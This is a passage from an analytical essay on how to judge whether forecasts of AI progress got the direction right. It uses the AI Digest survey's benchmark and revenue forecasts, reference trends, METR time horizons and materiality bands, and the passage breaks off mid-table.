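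Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The other two were OSWorld and FrontierMath. They also forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI published the results.

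| Measure | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 0.38% or 0.45%, depending on the months averaged | 2% | 0.625% |

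The baselines are less clear than they look in the table. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's FrontierMath score was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. AI Digest did not accept o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because the model had five attempts at each problem. On Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A respondent who forecast 40% was therefore predicting a rise from the stated baseline, but to a score lower than o1 had already achieved.

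None of this affects the seven direction calls. Every median forecast was above the baseline, and so was every outcome. A rule of always saying "up" would also have got all seven right, so the binomial test's p-value of $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$, or about 0.008, is little evidence of skill. Chance agreement is 100% when every forecast and outcome is "up", which makes the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic 0/0. Only revenue and public concern could have fallen without a change in the test or its scoring, and a coin flipper would get both right a quarter of the time.

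More varied calls wouldn't have helped. The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three ratings as having risen, though AI Digest had expected to leave the last one unresolved because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. With one half as the reference value, these forecasts add two hits and a miss, for a hit rate of 9 out of 10. Chance agreement is now also 90%. When all outcomes are rises, $p_y = 1$ and the formula for chance agreement reduces to $p_f$, the share of "up" calls. That share is also the hit rate, so no set of calls can beat chance on such questions.

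### Reference forecasts

A better test is whether forecasters can tell when a measure will rise by more than a simple rule predicts. The rule's prediction for the resolution date is the trend value $T$ defined earlier, and calls and outcomes are then "faster" or "slower" than that trend. A reasonable rule is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so always making the same call no longer works. But if the rule is nearly always too low, a forecaster who always says "faster" will nearly always be right without showing any skill. The evaluator therefore still has to calculate chance agreement, with "faster" and "slower" in place of "rise" and "fall".

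Four rules cover most cases. Let $y_{-k}$ be the value of the measure $k$ months before the baseline $y_0$, and let the question resolve $h$ months after it. The last column uses each rule to predict a benchmark's best score a year from now, given that it rose from 30% to 60% over the past year.

| Rule | Reference forecast $T$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $y_0$ | 60% |
| Linear trend | $y_0 + \frac{h}{k}(y_0 - y_{-k})$ | 90% |
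| Exponential trend | $y_0 \left(\frac{y_0}{y_{-k}}\right)^{h/k}$ | 120% |
| Trend in log-odds | $\frac{O}{1+O}$, where $O = o_0\left(\frac{o_0}{o_{-k}}\right)^{h/k}$ | 84% |

In the last rule, $o$ is the score turned into odds, $y/(1-y)$. A score of 30% is odds of 0.43 and a score of 60% is odds of 1.5, so the odds grew 3.5-fold in a year. Another 3.5-fold increase gives odds of 5.25, or a score of 84%. The rule is named after the logarithm of the odds, which rises by the same amount each year.

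The log-odds rule suits benchmarks because it can't predict a score above 100%. It behaves like exponential growth near zero, so a score that went from 2% to 4% would reach 7.8% next, against 8% on an exponential trend and 6% on a linear one. It slows down near the ceiling, as real scores tend to do when only the hardest problems are left. In the example, a forecast of 87% would be "slower" than the linear trend but "faster" than the log-odds trend, and the log-odds comparison is more sensible.

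An exponential trend is a suitable comparison for compute, which isn't near a limit and tends to grow by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. The median expert forecast for data-centre capacity in 2030 implies a doubling about every 4.4 years. Whether that counts as forecasting "faster" or "slower" growth depends on how quickly capacity had been doubling before. An exponential trend also suits revenue while companies are growing quickly. For measures that change slowly, such as public concern, a natural comparison is no change.

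None of these rules works well without a history. FrontierMath's best score went from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release. The log-odds rule would have predicted 83% one month later, but the best score was 40.7% after a year. RE-Bench has a different problem, because its ceiling isn't 100%. The theoretical maximum is 1.82 by Epoch AI's figures and around 2.0 according to AI Digest, so even the log-odds rule requires a judgment about the ceiling.

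### The survey against a published trend

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested log-odds trends and some more elaborate rules on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They fitted each rule to the older models and used it to predict the newer ones, counting only models that no earlier model had outscored. A log-odds trend in release date had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they first extrapolated models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

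Pimpale and colleagues used the second method to forecast January 2026 results on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. They published these forecasts in February 2025, shortly after the survey closed, which makes them a fair reference.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Trend forecast | Outcome | Call | Outcome direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | faster | slower |
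| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | slower | faster |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | faster | faster |

The median forecaster was right about direction all three times against the baseline, but only once against the trend. Three calls are far too few to show an absence of skill, and two of them are doubtful. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast differed from the trend by only one percentage point, which is hardly a disagreement (see the next section). The correct call on RE-Bench flatters the forecasters, because the trend came from runs in which METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models. The clearest case is Cybench, where the trend was 16 points too low and respondents forecast an even lower score.

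The reference trend depends heavily on how much effort goes into a model's tools and prompts. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 87% for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts and 54% for models with a simple setup. The actual score was 80.9%, so progress was slower than the first prediction and much faster than the second. The first is the right comparison because the survey asked for the best performance by anyone.

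An outdated baseline can also change whether a forecast counts as right about direction. Many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the old baseline and $19.2 billion from the new one. The median forecast of $16 billion therefore counts as "faster" than tripling from the old baseline but "slower" than tripling from the new one, while the actual $30.4 billion was faster than both. A forecaster who gave the median and saw only the old figure was right about direction given what they knew, but their forecast was still too low by almost half.

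### Faster or slower than which trend?

METR's time horizons show how much depends on the choice of trend even when everyone agrees that growth is exponential. The figures here are for 50% success, so they are longer than the 80% horizons that LEAP panelists forecast. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, has one of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every $D$ days, the reference forecast for the second date is

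$$T = 60 \times 2^{273/D}$$

Now imagine somebody who, in early 2025, forecast 250 minutes for November.

| Reference | $T$ in minutes | Call (forecast 250) | Outcome (320) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | faster | faster | right |
| Linear trend since GPT-4 (March 2023) | 82 | faster | faster | right |
| Doubling every 212 days | 146 | faster | faster | right |
| Doubling every four months | 283 | slower | faster | wrong |
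| Doubling every 104 days | 370 | slower | slower | right |
| Doubling every 89 days | 503 | slower | slower | right |

The horizon doubled about every 113 days over this period, which is faster than trend if the reference doubling time is longer than that and slower if it is shorter. An evaluator who picks the reference after seeing the outcome can therefore reach either verdict.

A useful reference for a forecast is a trend the forecaster could have known about. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported the 212-day doubling time as its main result, based on models from 2019 onwards. It also reported a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024 alone, but described that trend as too fragile to extrapolate. The 89-day figure dates from January 2026 and is fitted to models released since 2024, including Claude Opus 4.5. Because the fit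 includes the outcome data, nobody could have used it as a forecast. The 212-day trend is therefore the natural reference for a forecast made in March 2025, and progress was faster than that trend.

This conclusion is fairly robust to measurement error, but the others aren't. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That whole range is above 146 minutes, but it includes the predictions of 283, 370 and 503 minutes. If the estimate had been only 12% lower, progress would have counted as slower than the four-month doubling instead of faster. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

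The 60-minute starting point is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Kwa and colleagues argue that growth rates are more reliable than individual horizons, because an easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together. They also note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the long-run trend. Starting from the fitted line instead of the model's 60 minutes would therefore give a prediction below 146 minutes. A reference rule has to specify its starting point as well as its doubling time.

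### Human forecasters against simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) can be used to compare human forecasters with two of these rules. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June 2022 until forecasts closed on 31 October, with 169 participants who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups of their own type. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they could also earn rewards for predicting what their peers would say. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could also earn rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

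By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, but also bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or an extrapolation of the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, so the participants weren't simply bad forecasters.

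The XPT comparison is about accuracy, but it has some bearing on direction. A forecast that is closer to the outcome than the reference is must be on the correct side of the reference. But a forecast can be on the correct side and still be less accurate than the reference. On Cybench, the trend forecast was 66% and the outcome was 82%, so a forecast of 100% would have been correct that progress would be faster than the trend, but it would have missed by 18 points instead of 16. Forecasters who fail to beat a trend on accuracy may therefore still have some directional skill against it, especially if they tend to overshoot.

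The Forecasting Research Institute itself gives a reason for caution about the result. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued, and simple rules do well when little changes. One could argue that we therefore can't learn anything about AI from the result, since a lot changes in AI every year.

I don't think that argument gets very far, for two reasons.

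Forecasting change that doesn't happen is an error like any other. In the XPT, the median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50. A no-change rule has an advantage on such questions only because people expect too much change.

Rapid change also doesn't guarantee that forecasters will beat simple rules. COVID-19 numbers changed from week to week, and forecasters had strong incentives to predict them accurately. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from several teams. No team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, although some did at three and four weeks, mainly in the first wave. An equally weighted average of the forecasts was among the best performers,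 much like the median in XPT. For case numbers, Medical Xpress (2024) describes a comparison in which more than two-thirds of models failed to beat a forecast of no change and one-third failed to beat a linear trend.

Epidemics are an imperfect guide to AI because they come in waves. Extrapolating an upward trend just before a peak gives forecasts that are soon badly wrong, which may be why a no-change forecast was harder to beat than trend extrapolation. The best score on a benchmark has no such peaks, so a no-change forecast should be much easier to beat there, and trend extrapolation harder. The AI Digest survey fits the expectation about no-change forecasts. Its median forecasts were closer to the outcome than the baseline was on six of the seven measures, all except public concern, which hardly moved.

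Over short periods, even a benchmark score can change so little that a forecast of no change beats a bold one. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual best score as 74.5%. The scenario correctly predicted a rise, but its forecast was 10.5 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 2.5 points too low.

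## Materiality bands: when a change is large enough to count

By mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.5 points above the baseline in *AI 2027*, yet a forecast of no change would have been wrong about direction. A materiality band deals with such cases by counting small changes as flat. Let $x$ be the difference between a value and its reference value, and let $\tau$ (the Greek letter tau) be the band width:

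$$\text{direction} = \begin{cases} \text{up} & \text{if } x > \tau \\ \text{flat} & \text{if } -\tau \le x \le \tau \\ \text{down} & \text{if } x < -\tau \end{cases}$$

With a 5-point band, the 2.5-point rise counts as no change, so a forecast of no change is a hit and the scenario's forecast of a 13-point rise is a miss. With a band of zero width, the test uses only the sign of the change.

The rule also works for deviations from a trend, with $x = f - T$ for the forecast and $x = y - T$ for the outcome. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only one point above the trend, which made it a wrong call of "faster". With a 5-point band, the call becomes "on trend", while the outcome, 6.1 points below the trend, is still "slower". The forecast still counts as a miss, but the new label describes the error better, because the forecasters failed to foresee a slowdown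 and hardly predicted an acceleration.

### Points, percentages, logarithms and past variability

The unit of the band matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. Here are three rises of two points each. The last column uses the same log-odds as the trend rule for benchmark scores.

| Rise | In points | In percent | In logarithms | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
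| 50% to 52% | 2 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 2.1% | 0.02 | 0.71 |

A band in points treats the three rises alike, but it rules out some directions near the ends of the scale. With a 10-point band, a score below 10% cannot fall materially and a score above 90% cannot rise materially. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate in SWE-bench Verified's problems at between 5% and 10%, so a rise of more than 10 points from 80.9% may be close to impossible however good the models become.

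A percentage band measures a change relative to its baseline. When the baseline is near zero, almost any movement is material, and when it is exactly zero, the percentage is undefined. Near the ceiling, few rises can be material, since a score of 80% or more can rise by at most 25%. Equal rises and falls also give different percentages. A rise from 40 to 50 is 25%, but the fall back to 40 is 20%, so under a 22% band the rise is material and the fall counts as flat.

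Logarithms remove that asymmetry. The change $\ln(y/y_0)$ is 0.22 on the way up and −0.22 on the way down. It is nearly the same as the percentage change when the change is small, and it has the same problems when values are near 0% or 100%. It suits revenue, compute and time horizons, as an exponential trend does.

Log-odds measure changes in benchmark scores the same way near 0% and near 100%. A rise from 96% to 98%, which halves the failures, is as large as a rise from 2% to 4%, which doubles the successes. But near either end, a handful of tasks can count as a large change. On a 500-task test, a rise from 99.0% to 99.4% means solving two more tasks, and in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 50% to about 63%.

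A band can also be a multiple of how much the measure usually varies, which allows comparisons between measures in different units. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, define thresholds for daily US stock returns in standard deviations. A threshold of zero separates positive returns from the rest, and a threshold of one picks out large positive returns. They found stronger evidence of predictability for large returns than for returns in general. Part of that evidence doesn't reflect knowledge of direction, because past volatility helped to predict large returns but not whether a return would be positive.

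Suppose, for example, that changes average zero and follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones. The chance of a rise is 50% in both. The chance of a rise of more than 2 is 2.3% in calm periods and 25% in turbulent ones, and a fall of more than 2 is equally likely. Somebody who knows only that turbulence is coming can predict that flat outcomes will become rarer, but not which way the measure will move. An evaluator who uses a band therefore has to check that the forecaster's calls of "up" and "down" match the direction of the material changes.

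Past variability is a poor guide to how wide the band should be when a benchmark is near its maximum score. A benchmark that gained 20 points a year in the middle of its range may gain three a year above 90%, and a band calculated from the earlier years would classify all the later progress as flat.

### Banding the outcome, the forecast or both

If the band applies only to the outcome, every forecast still counts as a call of "up" or "down". Suppose the baseline is 60%, the band is 5 points and the forecast is 61%. If the outcome is 68%, the forecaster gets a hit for predicting a rise of one point. If the outcome is 62%, the forecaster gets a miss, although the error is only one point. Applying the band to the forecast as well makes it a call of "flat", which is a miss if the outcome is 68% and a hit if it is 62%.

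An outcome-only band makes sense for forecasters who were allowed to answer only "up" or "down". They couldn't predict a flat outcome, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count flat outcomes as misses or leave them out. Leaving them out is lenient, because forecasters aren't penalized for predicting large changes that never happen.

Many economists avoid the problem by merging "no change" with one of the other two answers, and Bespalova (2018), a thesis on evaluating survey forecasts, notes that most studies do this. The categories might then be "growth" and "no growth". This keeps the two-by-two table and its tests, but it also gives a forecaster who called "flat" full credit when the measure collapses. Bespalova describes an earlier study, by Hutson, Joutz and Stekler, that applied the band to the forecasts instead. It counted a survey score as a call of "up" or "down" only if the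 score was at least half a standard deviation from the survey's average, or a full standard deviation in another version.

Most forecasts of AI progress are numbers, so the natural choice is the same band on both sides. The experts' forecast that the share of inexperienced new hires will rise from about 7% to 7.8% counts as "flat" with a one-percentage-point band but "up" with a 10% relative band, because 0.8 is about 11% of 7.

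A median forecast can fall inside the band even when the forecaster expects a material change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance of a 10-point rise, a 45% chance of a 10-point fall and a 10% chance of no change. The median is no change, so a 5-point band classifies the forecast as "flat", although the forecaster is 90% sure that the change will be material. Where forecasters have given enough of their probability distribution, it is better to add up the probability in each category and choose the category with the largest total.

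### What survey respondents mean by "about the same"

Forecasters who answer in words have their own bands, which the evaluator can't see. Economists usually infer them with a method that Carlson and Parkin published in 1975. *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) explains it using the Ifo World Economic Survey, in which experts say whether inflation in six months will be higher, about the same or lower.

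The method assumes that a respondent answers "higher" only if they expect a change above some threshold $c$, and "lower" only if they expect one below $-c$. The range between is the indifference interval. It also assumes that expected changes follow a normal distribution across respondents, and that everyone has the same threshold. The shares of "higher" and "lower" answers then determine the average expected change $\mu$ as a multiple of $c$:

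$$\mu = c\,\frac{F + R}{F - R}, \qquad F = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share "lower"}), \quad R = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{share "higher"})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. If 10% answer "lower", 50% "about the same" and 40% "higher", then $F = -1.28$ and $R = 0.25$, so $\mu$ is $0.67c$. If the threshold $c$ is 0.2 percentage points, the average respondent expects inflation to rise by 0.13 points.

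To find $c$, Carlson and Parkin required expected changes to equal actual changes on average over the whole period. This assumes that the forecasts are unbiased, so the result cannot be used to test for bias. The method can also give nonsensical thresholds. Henzel and Wollmershäuser obtained 0.27 points for Germany and 0.72 for Japan, but −0.23 for the United States, which would put the threshold for "higher" below the threshold for "lower". American respondents kept predicting higher inflation in the early 1990s while inflation fell, so the method could match the averages only by reversing their answers. For Italy, leaving out one survey in which all 16 respondents answered "lower" changed the threshold from 0.65 to −8.19.

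In July 2004 Henzel and Wollmershäuser asked the survey's experts how far inflation would have to move before they stopped answering "about the same". The 285 complete and usable answers suggest an upper threshold of about 0.27 points plus 0.15 times the current inflation rate, and a lower threshold that is almost a mirror image. At 2% inflation the experts' band ran from −0.50 to +0.58 points, and at 10% from −1.6 to +1.8.

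A band with both a fixed and a proportional part also avoids the main weakness of a purely relative band, because the fixed part stops tiny changes from counting when the baseline is near zero. The size of the experts' thresholds is less useful. The inflation rate explained only about a third of the variation in them, so people evidently mean quite different things by the same words, and a threshold for inflation is a poor guide to what would count as a material change in AI.

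### Measurement noise as a ground for the width

The least controversial reason to call a change flat is that it is too small to distinguish from measurement error. If a test's $n$ tasks are a random sample of the tasks its developers could have set, a score of $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$ = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. For a 50% score on only 43 problems, it is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/43}$ = 0.076, or 7.6 points.

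A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own standard error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squares. SWE-bench Verified rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.8 points, so the standard error of the change is 2.7 points. If ability had not changed, the measured change would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero about 95% of the time, which gives a band of 5.2 points on each side. The same calculation for Cybench, which has 40 tasks, gives 19 points. A single 5-point band for all benchmarks would therefore be about right for SWE-bench Verified but much too narrow for Cybench.

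Treating two systems' scores as independent usually overstates the standard error of their difference, because systems that take the same test tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If two models with similar scores disagree on a share $d$ of the $n$ tasks, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares two versions of a model that had been shrunk to make it cheaper to run. On the same 1,000 mathematics problems, their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the first version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone solved 8.5%. With $d$ at 17.7%, the standard error is 1.3 points, against 2.0 if the scores were independent.

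Both percentages are shares of all 1,000 problems. They nearly cancel, so a small gap in scores is weak evidence that two models are alike.

Singh's main point is that failing to detect a difference does not show that the difference is small. To establish that a change is flat, an evaluator should declare the band in advance and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside it. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median rate of disagreement was 12%. At that rate, a test needs 1,855 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good models are within two points of each other. By the same formula, the narrowest band that could be confirmed is about 3.9 points with 500 tasks and about 13 points with 43, so a "flat" result on a very small test will often be inconclusive. Models from different companies probably disagree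 more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would require wider bands.

Sampling error also leaves out the choices people make in running and scoring a test. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers from the same model output raised the score on one test from 23.2% to 56.6%. Epoch AI revised the 2025 result for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks rely on live web data. For RE-Bench, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gave a mid-year best score that was read off a graph. That score and the final score of 1.13 each covered only five of the seven tasks.

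In March 2026 METR corrected its method for estimating time horizons, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the baseline dates from before the correction and the outcome from after it, a real rise of 25% can appear as no change, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. It is best to take both figures from the same edition. If that isn't possible, the band should be at least 25%. A band that wide would matter little for a forecast a year ahead, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows by 25% in about 39 days.

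How much this noise matters depends on the claim. A forecasting question normally resolves on the published score, and on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 80.9% is higher than 71.7% regardless of what the scores would have been on other tasks. Sampling error matters when the claim is that AI systems have become better at this kind of work.

### Changes that would alter a decision

Noise sets a minimum width for the band, but a measurable change can still be too small to matter. Bespalova lets the cut-off depend on the purpose. It can be just above zero to separate economic growth from recession, or around 2% to separate fast growth from slow. Hong and Chung note that a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate might act only if it expects the currency to fall beyond a certain threshold.

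This is the best ground in principle, because it ties the result to how someone uses the forecasts, but it is difficult to apply to benchmarks. Hardly anyone makes a decision because a score rose by five points, and people who do act on scores often care whether the score reaches a certain level. For example, a company might let an AI system fix software bugs unsupervised once it succeeds 85% of the time. A rise from 84% to 86% matters to this company, but a larger rise from 71.7% to 80.9% does not. A useful test for this company would use 85% as the reference value, with no band.

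Users also differ in what they count. A company that pays programmers to redo failed attempts would count failures, which fell by about a third, from 28.3% to 19.1%, with the rise to 80.9%. The band can also be asymmetric. A bank that has lent money to an AI company may care about a 10% fall in the company's revenue but not about a 50% rise.

In the AI Digest survey, a band width based on a decision is easiest to defend for revenue. For example, a supplier might need to build another factory if its customers' revenue more than doubles, which would justify a 100% band. Any such width for the benchmarks would be mostly invented.

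### The usual size of past changes

When there is no obvious decision to base the band's width on, economists often derive it from the data. Dick, MacDonald and Menkhoff (2014), in *Exchange Rate Forecasts and Expected Fundamentals*, did this for a monthly survey in which German financial professionals predicted whether interest rates, inflation and economic activity would rise, stay the same or fall over six months. Their sample covers 1,054 forecasters over 18 years. They coded each answer as 1, 0 or −1 and sorted the outcomes into the same three groups. By comparing the two, they found that people who forecast exchange rates well were also good at forecasting interest rates.

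Dick and colleagues chose symmetric bands that made flat outcomes as common as "no change" forecasts over the whole period. For German and euro-area inflation, 45% of forecasts were "no change", and a band of 0.345 percentage points made 45% of outcomes flat. The same method gave 2.2 points for the growth of industrial production and 11% for short-term interest rates, so when the interest rate was 4%, a move of up to 0.44 points counted as flat.

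If the professionals answer "no change" too often because they are unsure, this method hides the error by widening the band until flat outcomes are as common as those answers. The method also needs the outcomes, so nobody could have announced these exact widths when the survey began.

Matching the shares would barely work for AI forecasts. None of the seven median forecasts in the AI Digest survey equals its baseline, so the band would be too narrow to make any outcome flat. A band set in standard deviations can also be too narrow when a measure rises steadily. If a benchmark gains between 9 and 11 points every year, the standard deviation of its changes is at most about one point, and every change is material. Setting the width to the average change of 10 points instead makes an ordinary year flat or barely material, which amounts to comparing each change with the trend.

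Of these grounds, then, only measurement noise gives a usable band width for most AI benchmarks, and that width is a minimum. Choosing a width above the minimum is largely a matter of judgment, so it is worth checking how much the results depend on that choice.

### The AI Digest survey at several widths

The next table applies the same band to the median forecasts and the outcomes. "Flat" means both were inside the band, which also counts as a hit. One point on RE-Bench is 0.01 on its scale. The table omits revenue because it is in dollars.

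| Measure (baseline) | Forecast change | Outcome change | 0 points | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (0.60) | +50 | +53 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| SWE-bench Verified (55%) | +33 | +25.9 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss |
| SWE-bench Verified (71.7%) | +16.3 | +9.2 | hit | hit | hit | miss | flat | flat |
| Cybench (35%) | +27 | +47 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss |
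| OSWorld (24.5%) | +35.5 | +48.1 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| FrontierMath (2%) | +38 | +38.7 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| FrontierMath (24%) | +16 | +16.7 | hit | hit | hit | hit | flat | flat |
| Public concern (0.45%) | +1.55 | +0.175 | hit | miss | flat | flat | flat | flat |

With a 10-point band, the rise on SWE-bench Verified counts as material when measured from the earlier baseline of 55%, but as flat when measured from the later one of 71.7%. Epoch AI says that the survey's reference figures changed several weeks after it opened, and that some respondents still reasoned from 55%. The fairest method would be to split respondents by the baseline they saw and score each group's median separately. The split would also matter for FrontierMath, where the median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was well below the eventual result and the median of later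 forecasts was somewhat above it. The pooled forecast of 40% was therefore accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

A relative band gives different results. These results leave out RE-Bench because a score of zero there only means matching the starting code's performance, so percentage changes in the score are arbitrary.

| Measure (baseline) | Forecast change | Outcome change | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
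|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (55%) | +60% | +47% | hit | hit | miss | flat |
| SWE-bench Verified (71.7%) | +23% | +13% | hit | flat | flat | flat |
| Cybench (35%) | +77% | +134% | hit | hit | hit | miss |
| OSWorld (24.5%) | +145% | +196% | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| FrontierMath (2%) | +1,900% | +1,935% | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| FrontierMath (24%) | +67% | +70% | hit | hit | hit | flat |
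| AI company revenue ($4.7 billion) | +240% | +547% | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| Public concern (0.38%) | +426% | +64% | hit | hit | hit | miss |
| Public concern (0.45%) | +344% | +39% | hit | hit | miss | miss |

Public concern shows the difference most clearly. The baseline was 0.45%, the forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. A one-point band turns this hit into a miss, because the forecasters predicted a rise of more than one point and the actual rise was smaller. Under a 25% relative band it is still a hit, because the outcome was 39% above the baseline.

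The one-point verdict seems right. If each of the two averages were based on 4,000 answers, the standard error of the change would be about 0.16 points, almost as large as the change of 0.175 points. Choosing different months for the baseline also moves the change by 0.07 points. When the baseline is this low, a relative band needs a minimum size in points.

The number of hits can rise or fall as the band widens. With the later baselines, the six measures in the first table together produce 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 and 5 hits at successively wider bands. When the forecast and the outcome are both above the baseline, the call is a miss only if the band is wide enough to cover the smaller change but not the larger one. On SWE-bench Verified, that means widths from 9.2 up to 16.3 points with the later baseline and from 25.9 up to 33 with the earlier one. Changing the baseline moves this range but leaves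 its length at 7.1 points, which is the forecast's error (88 − 80.9).

### The objection to any cut-off

Any band classifies nearly equal changes differently if they fall on either side of its edge. Measured from the later baseline, the SWE-bench Verified score had to exceed 81.7% to pass a 10-point band, and it reached 80.9%. That shortfall of 0.8 points is about four of the 500 tasks, well within the standard error. A band can also count a forecast as a miss when it is more accurate than one counted as a hit. With a 16.5-point band and the later baseline, the FrontierMath forecast is a miss with an error of 0.7 points, while the SWE-bench Verified forecast is a hit with an error ten times as large.

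Dropping the band doesn't solve this, because scoring by sign alone still imposes a cut-off at zero. A rise of 0.1 points and a fall of 0.1 points go into opposite categories, though noise is most likely to determine the sign when changes are this small.

Reporting several widths helps more, because readers can see whether the width changes the verdict. In the first table, the verdict on OSWorld is the same at every width shown, while the verdict on SWE-bench Verified depends on both the width and the baseline. But when the widths give different verdicts, someone still has to decide which one counts.

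Adding more widths also moves the evaluation back toward measuring accuracy, which a directional test is supposed to set aside. The range of widths that produce a miss is as long as the forecast's error, so a complete report of hits and misses at every width contains the same information as the size of the error. This also holds for forecasts on the wrong side of the baseline, if a call of "up" against a material fall counts as two misses.

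An evaluator can also keep the categories for the forecasts but weight the outcomes by size. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) introduces a test for users who care about the size of a change as well as its direction, such as investors, and finds that the exchange-rate forecasts in the World Economic Survey do better on this basis. Similarly, Dick and colleagues calculated what an investor would have earned by trading on each exchange-rate forecast, partly because sorting the outcomes into three groups loses information. They used bands only for measures that nobody can trade. AI benchmarks can't be traded either, so there is no market price for a point on FrontierMath. An evaluator who weights by points is therefore assuming that a rise from 2% to 12% matters as much as a rise from 80% to 90%.

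## How band width changes the verdict

Widening a band turns some outcomes, and usually some forecasts, into "flat". This changes both the hit rate and the agreement expected by chance, and only the gap between the two is evidence of skill. The next table uses the AI Digest survey as an example. It applies each band to the median forecast and the outcome for the survey's six non-revenue measures, using the later baselines. None of the measures fell, so "flat" replaces "down" in the exact test.

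| Band in points | Calls (up, flat) | Outcomes (up, flat) | Hit rate | Chance agreement | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1 | 6, 0 | 5, 1 | 83% | 83% | none |
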